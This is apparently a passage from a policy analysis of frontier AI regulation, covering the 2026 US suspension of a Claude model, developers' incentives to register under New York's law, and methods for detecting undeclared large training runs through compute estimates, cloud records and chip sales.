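The Commerce Department used the preserved powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June the department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

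The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the power extended that far, because a foreign user who sends a question to an American server never receives the model's parameters or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

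The trigger was Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws it uncovered as minor and already known. The company later reported that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack.

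Anthropic's prior cooperation is less disputed. It had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, adds that officials did not object when the company announced its plans.

The department eased the order on 26 June so that listed organisations could use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to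 important models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing for joint research.

The dispute also hurt customers. Businesses that had built Fable into their software lost access to it within hours, and the National Law Review advised them to search their systems for tools that might still be sending requests to it.

### Whether discretionary powers work as indirect penalties

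In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), a law firm had warned that taking part might become "de facto mandatory", because a company that declined the invitation could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. On this view, a voluntary scheme carries an indirect penalty whenever the government running it has powers it could use against companies that stay out. Officials don't have to announce the penalty for developers to anticipate it.

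OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) points out that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against proceeding without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's account of The Information's report. Altman objected in public to "the government picking the customers", as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports, but the company complied. Anthropic also had reasons to make peace. Bove notes that it was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

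The threat of a damaging order encourages developers to join a scheme only if joining makes an order less likely. Let *p* be the chance of an order for a developer that stays out, *q* the chance for one that joins, and *L* the loss from an order. Joining saves the developer (*p* − *q*) × *L* on average. If an order would cost $1 billion and joining cuts the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, joining is worth $20 million. If joining leaves the risk at 10 per cent, it is worth nothing, however large the loss from an order.

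Anthropic's case suggests that the difference may be small, since the company had shared its model with officials and still received an order. Joining could even raise the risk, because sharing a model also reveals its weaknesses to officials. Because the thresholds are classified, developers can hardly estimate either probability. Politics may matter more than participation. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The R Street Institute expects arbitrary enforcement to encourage developers to game the rules and comply selectively.

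Both arguments are partly right. The June events put heavy pressure on two companies, and both gave the government more access than any law required. But officials were pressing developers they already knew, over models that had already worried them. The episode would not have made unknown developers come forward, which is the main purpose of a register. The pressure also had no fixed limit. A law that withholds a contract until a company files a form requires only the form, whereas OpenAI ended up letting officials approve its customers.

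A later agreement relies even more on goodwill. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits but has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027. A company that missed those dates would lose no stated benefit.

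Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Such a law could give developers a reason to register by guaranteeing registered developers written reasons and a few days to fix a problem before an order took effect, except in an emergency. After June 2026, developers would readily see the value of that guarantee, and officials would need the contact details on the register to send the notice.

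## Working out whether the loss outweighs the cost of registering

A developer has good reason to register only if it is likely to lose more by staying off the register than by registering. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in another way. If an offence brings in *Y* and the offender pays a penalty *f* with probability *p*, the average gain is *Y* − *pf*. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as violent crime, and it needs only small changes to cover a developer that hasn't registered.

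### The condition for registering

An unregistered developer risks losing a benefit as well as paying a fine. If it cares only about average gains and losses, it registers when

*C* < *g* × *k* × *B* + *p* × *F*

Here *C* is the full cost of registering, *B* is the value of the benefit to the developer, *g* is the chance that a gatekeeper checks the register, and *k* is the chance that the authority then withholds the benefit. *p* is the chance of a fine, and *F* is its size. All amounts must cover the same period, such as a year. Suppose a gatekeeper checks half the time, and the authority withholds a contract worth $40 million to the developer after one check in ten. The threat of losing the contract then adds $2 million to the expected cost of not registering.

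The form is a small part of the cost *C*, since a lawyer could complete it in a day or two. *C* also includes any fee and the duties that registration brings. In New York, a large developer owes the state its safety framework and risk summaries whether or not it registers, so registration legally adds only the form and the fee. But a company that hopes to ignore all these duties unnoticed could no longer do so once it registered, so its *C* includes the duties as well. *C* is much lower for a company that already follows California's nearly identical rules.

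The benefit *B* includes only what the developer can't replace, and only for as long as the loss lasts. If a company makes $50 million a year in a state and loses access for ten days before it files the form, it loses about $1.4 million. If registering late restores the benefit at once, waiting until somebody asks can cost the developer little.

The best measurements of these terms come from a US rule on passports. Since 2018 the State Department has been able to refuse a passport to anyone with a large overdue tax debt, initially $50,000 or more. *Do Collateral Sanctions Work?* (Organ, Ruda and colleagues, 2021) estimated that only about 8 per cent of the debtors covered by the rule would need to renew a passport within two years. For the other debtors, *g* was close to zero in that period, however much they valued travelling.

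When the department did refuse a passport, 49.4 per cent of the debtors cleared their status within six months, compared with 29.9 per cent of a random sample of other debtors under the same restriction. Most of the extra response came from people agreeing to pay in instalments, and only 2.5 per cent paid in full. About half did nothing that restored their access. Organ and colleagues infer that a passport was worth less to these people than the easiest way of getting it back would have cost them (*B* was smaller than *C*). They also compared debtors who received a warning letter with a random 5 per cent to whom the tax service sent no letter, and found that the letter alone had a smaller effect than a refusal. The study shows that a threat is weaker than the penalty itself, but the people refused a passport had applied despite a warning, so they may not be typical debtors, and all of them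 were individuals rather than companies with legal departments.

The condition also assumes that a developer is indifferent to risk, so that doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker showed that someone who dislikes risk responds more to the size of a penalty, and someone who likes risk responds more to its probability. A cautious company with shareholders to reassure might therefore register to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing its New York business, even if the average loss was below *C*. A young laboratory whose survival already depends on its next model might accept that risk instead of registering.

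### New York's fine and its bar on operating

Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, about 0.07 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty to register begins. Registering probably costs more, because the state can pass its operating costs on to large developers. It has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* (2026). If six developers shared the whole sum equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, nearly five times a year's fines.

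The Act partly corrects for this, because the office can recover an unpaid fee as well as the fine. If the office caught a company after a year, the company would owe about $2.1 million in total. But a company that cared only about these sums would still not register unless it thought the chance of having to pay was above 83 per cent. The wording leaves unsettled whether the attorney general's penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation would also apply. If it did, the figure would drop to 56 per cent.

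For a famous company the chance may well be that high. For any other company, the bar on operating has to make registering worthwhile, and on paper it easily does. Suppose a company makes a profit of $50 million a year in New York and sees an even chance of having to pay the fine and the back fee. Its expected payment is about $0.7 million less than the fee it would save. A 1.4 per cent chance of losing a year's New York profit makes up the difference. But if the company could end the bar after ten days by registering, the chance of being barred would have to be about 50 per cent.

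A 50 per cent chance seems too high. Customers have no duty to check New York's list, so *g* and *k* together amount to the chance that the state goes to court and wins. The Act sets out no power to shut a company down. According to WRFA, in September the office that runs the register had only just made its first full-time hire, and the state had not decided its size. A very small staff can keep track of half a dozen companies, but suing one of the richest companies in the world is a job for the attorney general. A judge would probably also let the company file its statement before ordering it to stop, and filing would end most of the case. The company would then have registered late and lost little by waiting.

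### Four developers

The figures in the table are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year. Each *F* is a year of New York's daily penalty plus the unpaid fee.

| Developer | *C* | *B* | *g* | *k* | *p* | *F* | Expected loss | Registers? | Weak term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US company selling in New York | 3 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 21.9 | Yes | *k* |
| Foreign open-weight developer, no office in the state | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | No | *B* |
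| Company that trains for internal use only | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.6 | No | *g* |
| State-backed foreign laboratory | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 20 | No | *C* |

For the large US company, the expected loss comfortably exceeds the cost of registering, even though the company sees only a 10 per cent chance that the state will enforce the bar. It would still register if that chance were 1 per cent. If it were sure that the state would never enforce the bar, the expected fine of $1.9 million would be less than the $3 million cost, and the company would register only out of habit, concern for its reputation or respect for the law. Those motives probably explain more of large companies' behaviour than the formula does.

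The open-weight developer, whose model anyone can download and run, makes little money in New York, so the state has little to take away. Better enforcement wouldn't help, because even if every probability were 1, the developer would expect to lose $4.1 million, which is still less than the cost of registering. It could also stop dealing with New Yorkers and give up the $2 million.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, work out what happens when the people a law regulates can leave like this. In their example, an inspector checks everyone but gets one case in four wrong. Complying costs each participant between 0 and 1. Some participants gain 1.5 from the regulated activity and others only 0.5. When the fine is 1, half of the high-gain participants and a quarter of the low-gain ones comply, and the rest of the low-gain participants leave. Doubling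 the fine makes all the high-gain participants comply but drives out all the low-gain ones, because even if they comply, their expected loss from mistaken fines is now as large as their gain. If more than two-thirds of participants are low-gain, the heavier fine reduces the number who comply.

New York's unclear rule on material changes could produce such mistakes. A developer that has left the state avoids that risk, but New Yorkers can keep running copies of its model that they have already downloaded. This is a worse result for a register than a late entry, because officials lose their contact at the developer while the model can still be used in the state.

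Suppose the company that trains for internal use is an investment firm that runs its own model for trading. It would lose a great deal if it had to switch the model off, but it has no customers who would ask for proof of registration, and perhaps nobody outside the firm knows the model exists. Even if the state raised *B* fivefold, the firm would not register unless a supplier it cannot do without checked. If its cloud or chip company had to check for registration before supplying it, and did so nine times in ten, the expected loss would rise from $0.6 million to about $45 million, enough to make the firm register. This is the main attraction of making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. Its author expects the largest runs to need tens of millions of today's chips by 2030, and a company could hardly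 collect so many without a supplier noticing.

Money is a poor measure of the stakes for the state-backed laboratory. Its government may regard a list of owners and contacts as a security matter and may make up any lost sales from public funds. The $100 million in the table represents this reluctance to register, and the true figure could be far higher. The fine may not apply at all, because New York's duties fall on a "person", a definition that lists companies and partnerships and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A company owned by a foreign state is still a company, but a ministry's own laboratory could argue that it isn't a person under the Act. Officials would do better to look for such a laboratory through intelligence and diplomacy than to design a larger penalty for it.

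### When officials need the developer

The formula treats *k* and *B* as independent, but officials become less willing to withhold a benefit as it becomes more valuable. If they withhold a $10 million benefit half the time, a developer's expected loss is $5 million. If they would withhold a $1 billion benefit only once in 500 cases, the expected loss is $2 million.

In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save on police and courts by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more severely. Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. The argument is most convincing for fines, which move money from the offender to the public and so cost society little beyond the expense of collecting them. Most other punishments hurt bystanders as well as the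 offender. If a bar on operating cost a developer $400 million and its New York customers another $300 million, society would lose $700 million and the state would collect nothing.

Those customers may include the government. A state agency that uses a developer's model to handle benefit claims would have to find another model or go back to doing the work by hand. In return, officials would get a few names and addresses, most of which they could already find on the company's website. The official deciding whether to impose the penalty will be tempted to send another letter instead.

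The export controls on Claude Fable 5 show that a government will sometimes cut off a leading model when it is alarmed about security, though federal agencies were among the first to get access back. A failure to register would cause much less alarm than a reported flaw in a model's safeguards. The fine for late clinical trial results, which the FDA has never imposed, is probably a better guide to how a government would treat a developer whose only offense was not registering.

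Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) explain in *Carrots vs. Sticks* that a ruler who lacks the means to punish people can't credibly threaten them, even if everyone would obey and the punishment would never be needed. They mention economic boycotts, which often cost the country that imposes them as much as the target. But the means to punish one person can be enough to deter a whole group. In their example, a dictator with a single bullet threatens people one at a time. Each obeys, so the bullet is still there for the next person. This works only if people know who is next and can't agree to resist together.

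A state might manage without any one leading developer but not without all of them. It could announce that it would act first against whichever company had gone unregistered longest. No company would want to be that one, so each would have a reason to register before its rivals. This could fail because half a dozen large companies can coordinate much more easily than the subjects of a dictator who uses the same tactic. If they all challenged the duty to register and refused to comply until a court had ruled, the state could not realistically bar them all.

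### Losses that officials are willing to impose

Scholars of regulation usually recommend starting with mild measures. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described an enforcement pyramid. A regulator does most of its work at the base, by persuading and warning companies. It moves up to fines, and then to suspending or revoking a licence, only when a company keeps refusing to comply. They warned that if a regulator has only a drastic sanction, using it will be politically impossible except in extreme cases, so companies learn to ignore the threat. The severe sanctions at the top still matter, because companies cooperate with the milder measures partly to avoid them.

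New York has the mildest and most severe enforcement steps but few in between. Under a fuller scheme, the state might send a notice on the first day a statement was missing. After 30 days it would publish the company's name as unregistered and stop awarding it new contracts. After 60 days the company could not release new models or take on new business customers in the state, though existing customers would keep their service. Officials would ask a court to stop the company operating only after 120 days, with exceptions for hospitals and emergency services. They would hesitate much less over the early steps. If new contracts were worth $10 million to a company and the state withheld them in four cases out of five, the expected loss would be $8 million, twice the $4 million expected loss from a 1 per cent chance of losing a $400 million business.

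Each early step should follow automatically from the date, because officials who must decide to impose a loss can put it off indefinitely. If the purchasing system rejects unregistered bidders by default, someone has to decide to let one through. The law could allow such waivers but require a named official to sign each one, publish the reasons and set an end date. An agency that needed a model could then keep it without quietly ending the threat to other developers. But an automatic rule could also penalize companies that have made a harmless mistake.

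A cure period, a fixed time to correct a failure before the loss begins, deals with most such mistakes and makes a company less likely to leave the state for fear of a wrongful penalty. California's programme for its 500 largest tax debtors, which publishes their names and can suspend their licences, suggests that the notice should set a firm deadline. *Non-Monetary Sanctions as Tax Enforcement Tools* found that preliminary letters had little effect, but that the official notice, which had such a deadline, significantly increased compliance. Avoidance also rose after the official notice, as the share of debtors who had become ineligible for publication, for example by showing financial hardship or filing for bankruptcy, went up by 20 percentage points. An AI developer could similarly use a cure period to move a model out of the state or rearrange its affiliates to bring its revenue below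 the threshold. Whether a company is covered should therefore depend on its circumstances on the day the notice goes out.

Companies could also use every cure period to delay registering without penalty. A full training run can take less than 120 days, so a company that waited for the last step might finish one before it had to register. Calculating fees and fines from the original due date would help, as would allowing only one full cure period every two years.

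The fine is worth keeping in reserve for developers that want nothing the state can withhold, and it doesn't have to be very large. For the large US company in the table, a penalty of about $4,400 a day would make registering cheaper even if the state never enforced the bar, as long as the company saw a 90% chance of having to pay. Setting such a penalty would be a small change to the Act compared with building a credible way to shut a company down. It wouldn't help with the internal model that no one has noticed, because the chance of detection has to rise first.

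### Rewards for registering

A state could instead pay developers to register. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest start from the result that a $100 reward and a $100 penalty have the same effect on someone indifferent to risk, if the chance of receiving the reward equals the chance of suffering the penalty. Mistakes weaken both equally, so if officials misjudge one in ten of the people who obey and one in ten of those who don't, either incentive keeps only 80 per cent of its effect.

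Rewards and penalties cost a government different amounts, because it pays rewards to those who comply and applies penalties to those who don't. If each reward costs as much to administer as each penalty and officials make no mistakes, rewards are cheaper only when fewer than half of people comply. A register with so few of the required entries is nearly useless, so penalties have the advantage. Penalties also suit duties that everyone can perform, such as registration, since any company that can train a frontier model can fill in a form. Rewards are better when officials don't know who is able to do something difficult, such as composing good music.

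Rewards are especially useful for a register because companies come forward to claim them. A company unknown to officials has good reason to keep quiet about a penalty it might owe, but it must identify itself to collect a reward. A modest reward is therefore most useful for new or obscure developers, while penalties are enough for well-known ones.

Many indirect penalties lie between the two. One example is a tax break that a company receives in advance and must repay if officials find it unregistered, which Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call an annullable carrot. If people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, taking back a benefit will affect them more than offering it would. However, a company that officials never inspect keeps the tax break even if it hasn't registered, so some of the money is wasted. Officials can avoid this by paying only after they check the register,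 and the check costs almost nothing if the register is electronic.

New York currently discourages registration by billing the developers that register for the cost of the office. The state could waive the first year's fee for any developer that files on time. Under the equal shares assumed above, the waiver would save each company about $1.7 million, more than the daily penalty would total over four years. It would cost the state at most $10.4 million. The companies most likely to notice the offer are those just reaching the threshold, for which the fee is the largest part of the cost of registering.

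## Finding developers and training runs that are missing from the register

An indirect penalty requires little investigation when the developer has to apply for the benefit being withheld. To fine a company, officials must find it, show that the law covers it and prove that it failed to register. A purchasing office only has to check whether the developer seeking a contract is on the register.

If the gatekeeper can't tell whether a company missing from the register is below the compute threshold, it can ask the company to state in writing how much compute it used to train its largest model. A company that should have registered must then register, give up the benefit, or sign a false statement, which would be stronger evidence against it than its failure to register.

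If the developer never asks for anything, none of this helps, and officials have to search as hard as they would to impose a fine.

### A famous company and a hidden run

A well-known company that has not filed is easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027. The leading developers release several models each, so there are fewer companies than models, and one employee could check them all against the register in a day or two. Any remaining doubts would be about facts the company holds, such as its exact compute and, if it is private, its revenue, and a letter asking for both would settle most cases.

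A training run that nobody outside the company has heard of is much harder to find. If the company is already registered, the only thing missing is the run's entry in a register of models or runs. If the company isn't known for AI, like a trading firm with its own model, officials won't find it on any list of AI developers. They need records from someone who sold, rented out or powered the computers, or a report from someone who worked on the run.

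| Source | Who holds it | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements and model cards | Developers, who publish them | Released models, sometimes with hardware and compute | Often no compute figure; few internal models |
| Independent databases | Research groups such as Epoch AI | Estimated compute of announced models | Error of a factor of 3 to 30 |
| Cloud customer records | Cloud companies | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Purpose of the work uncertain; nothing on developers' own data centres |
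| Data centre and chip sales records | Chip makers, exporters, power companies, planning offices | Who has enough chips for a large run | Little about what the chips are doing |
| Staff reports | Employees and contractors | Runs with no public trace | Someone has to take the risk of reporting |

### Announcements and independent estimates

A model card is a developer's description of a model it is releasing. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, uses a checklist that would give officials most of what they need: the chip-hours of the final training run, the type and number of chips, and the firm that supplied them. The checklist allows chip-hours to be rounded to one significant figure. That is precise enough for most models but not for one near a threshold, since a reported 100 million hours could be anything from 95 to 150 million.

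Companies sometimes reveal a model they haven't released. In November 2026 OpenAI published a graph of its models' log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the graph included an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Officials could learn from the graph that this model exists, but they couldn't convert its score into FLOP, and the score doesn't cover any training after pretraining.

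Epoch AI estimates the missing compute figures from published numbers where it can, and otherwise from a model's design and training data or from the hardware and the length of the run. Its *Data on AI Models* labels each record by its likely error. "Confident" records are accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" ones to within 10 and "Speculative" ones to within 30. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5. Even if that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an official could not tell from it whether GPT-5 crossed New York's threshold.

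Such databases also have gaps. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. The proportion of doubtful cases is probably lower at 10^26 FLOP, where there are fewer models and each gets more attention. But the databases start from public announcements, so they miss models that developers keep secret.

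Officials should therefore treat an estimate as a reason to ask the developer about the model. If estimates can be off by a factor of 3, officials would need to ask about every model estimated above about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid missing one above 10^26. Answering would take developers little effort. The National Law Review already advises them to keep a memorandum of their computing assumptions, and the office could ask for a copy.

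### Estimating the compute in a training run

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, works through both as the EU sets them out. The first starts from the model. During training, a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and roughly twice as many to work out how the parameter should change. So

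compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4 per cent below the threshold in New York and California.

The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose the developer used 30,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the run would have used 2.57 × 10^26 FLOP, so it crossed the threshold if utilisation was above 39 per cent. The developer can calculate from its token count that utilisation was about 37 per cent, which puts the run below the threshold. An outsider has to guess, and a guess of 40 per cent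 would put the same run above it.

| Calculation for the same run | FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| From parameters and tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus 5 per cent for reinforcement learning | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| From hardware, 30 per cent utilisation | 7.7 × 10^25 | No |
| From hardware, 40 per cent utilisation | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| From hardware, 70 per cent utilisation | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
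| From hardware, 40 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak | 2.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The range in the table is realistic. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives utilisation of 40 to 70 per cent for frontier training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, measured averages of 21, 14 and 8 per cent in different phases of training. For the larger Thomson model, the developers' estimate from measured utilisation was about 2.2 times what an assumed flat 30 per cent would have given. An outsider may also not know whether a developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed.

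The first formula is also uncertain. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), the multiplier varies from 5 to 8 depending on the model's design, although 6 is the usual value for models like GPT. Many large models are also "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. If the model in the example had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 400 billion for each token, an outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its compute fivefold.

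The developer has the token counts and machine logs, so it can usually do this calculation far more accurately than an official can. The law could therefore treat any developer with an outside estimate above 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP as covered until it files its own calculation, using a prescribed method that states which stages of training count. Officials would need to prove an exact figure only if they suspected the developer's calculation was false.

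### Customer checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies have most of the numbers in the hardware formula. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, explain that cloud companies already record which chips each customer reserves, how long the customer rents them, network traffic and energy use, and that some also record how hard each chip is working. They don't collect the customer's code or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. Because of this concentration, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using cloud companies as a "first line of detection".

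The United States does not yet require cloud companies to report domestic developers' large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Cloud companies would have had to verify customers' names, addresses and means of payment, and keep the IP addresses they logged in from, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024). They would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model. The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025. Even if it had, an American developer could have rented enough chips for a frontier run without being reported.

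The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also concerns foreign customers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre is providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so any covered customer capable of a frontier run is far above the limit.

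The way this rule makes exporters check data centres would suit a register well. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these checks as essential. Officials don't have to find every customer themselves, because a data centre that keeps its customers secret risks losing its supply of chips.

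However, the rule depends on where the customer is based, not on registration, and it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the government will clarify that gap, but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

### Reporting large customers or refusing them

Researchers have proposed broader duties for cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would have them share information with one another and look for warning signs, such as usage that resembles training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by requiring them to refuse computing above a threshold to anyone whose identity they had not verified. To enforce registration,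 cloud companies would also ask for a registration number.

Legislators would have to decide how large an order should trigger the check. The run in the example took 72 million H100-hours, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. If each company had to report any customer that used 7.2 million hours, a tenth of the run, a developer couldn't split the run among them without at least one having to report it. The companies would also have to check who owned each account, because a customer could open several with the same provider.

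Seferis and Fist conclude that authorities could probably detect divided training runs if cloud companies sent their reports to one central body. They base this on evasion scenarios analysed under stated assumptions, including central reporting, which exists only in part. The main difficulty is political, because a developer can rent computing in several countries, whose governments would have to share the reports.

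A low trigger is suitable for reports but not for refusals. A customer would reach 7.2 million chip-hours by using 3,000 chips for 100 days, which a popular app might need to answer its users. Since cloud companies can't read their customers' code, they will sometimes mistake such an app for a training run. The mistake leads only to a letter from an official if the company files a report, but could shut the app down if the company refuses service. Cloud companies could report customers who reach a tenth of a run's compute and refuse service only at half, and only if the customer had supplied neither a registration number nor a statement of its compute.

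### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains on its own computers has no cloud company to check it. Google, which both develops models and rents out computing power, would be checking itself. Rahman points out that a frontier data centre uses too much power and land to hide, so officials can look for one in satellite images and electricity data. From this evidence they can learn that a company could carry out a large training run, but not whether it has.

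Chip sales have the same limitation, and the totals are too imprecise to reveal one run. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a database showing that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Manufacturers often don't disclose exact sales, so the figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 30,000 chips in the example are 0.2 per cent of that total. An error of 1 per cent would amount to 150,000 chips, enough for five such runs at once.

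Records that name each buyer would be more useful. Under the November export rule, exporters can ship to US-headquartered buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, without the newly required licence if they report the shipments every month. Officials could use a similar record of domestic sales to see which companies had bought enough chips for a frontier run, but they would still have to ask what the chips were for.

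A company new to AI would struggle to build up such a stock unnoticed. On Rahman's cost assumptions, 30,000 H100s would cost $750 million, or about $1.5 billion once installed in a cluster. Rahman finds that a developer could instead spread a run over many small sites, but this would cost much more and involve more staff and purchases for investigators to trace. I think a hidden run is more likely at a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips and uses a fraction of them for a model it hasn't declared.

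To find that run, officials would need records of how the company uses its chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving auditors anonymous usage reports from the largest data centres. An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The test would not reveal what the chip was working on.

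### Accounting for all of a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such records. The plan is meant to verify that AI companies are slowing down, which they would do by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log all the compute it uses, including the chip type, the hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also log the code, the data and any further jobs they started.

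The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the work by purpose and estimate how much capacity was idle. It might publish the results every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that were not capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify what it published. In one illustrative disclosure, capabilities research uses 64 per cent of the company's compute and serving customers uses 19 per cent.

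A register would need only part of this. Officials would have to identify every job that contributed to a particular model and add up the operations, and the links between jobs in the log would help them do so. They wouldn't have to decide whether a project makes models more capable, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define.

Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could then have 60,000 chips unaccounted for, twice as many as the example run used. A company with 100,000 could have 6,000 unaccounted for, which would take 500 days to complete the same run. The method would work best on medium-sized developers, while the largest could still hide a run near the threshold. Dean and Larsen also list computing obtained outside the company as a loophole,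 which reports from cloud companies could help close.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a stronger form of evidence, which would let a cluster's operator prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work. This evidence wouldn't show whether the declared work followed the rules.

Accounting on this scale makes sense if governments want the information anyway, for example to enforce a slowdown. Officials could then check it against the register with little extra work. Doing it only to complete a list of names and addresses would be excessive.

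### Reports from staff

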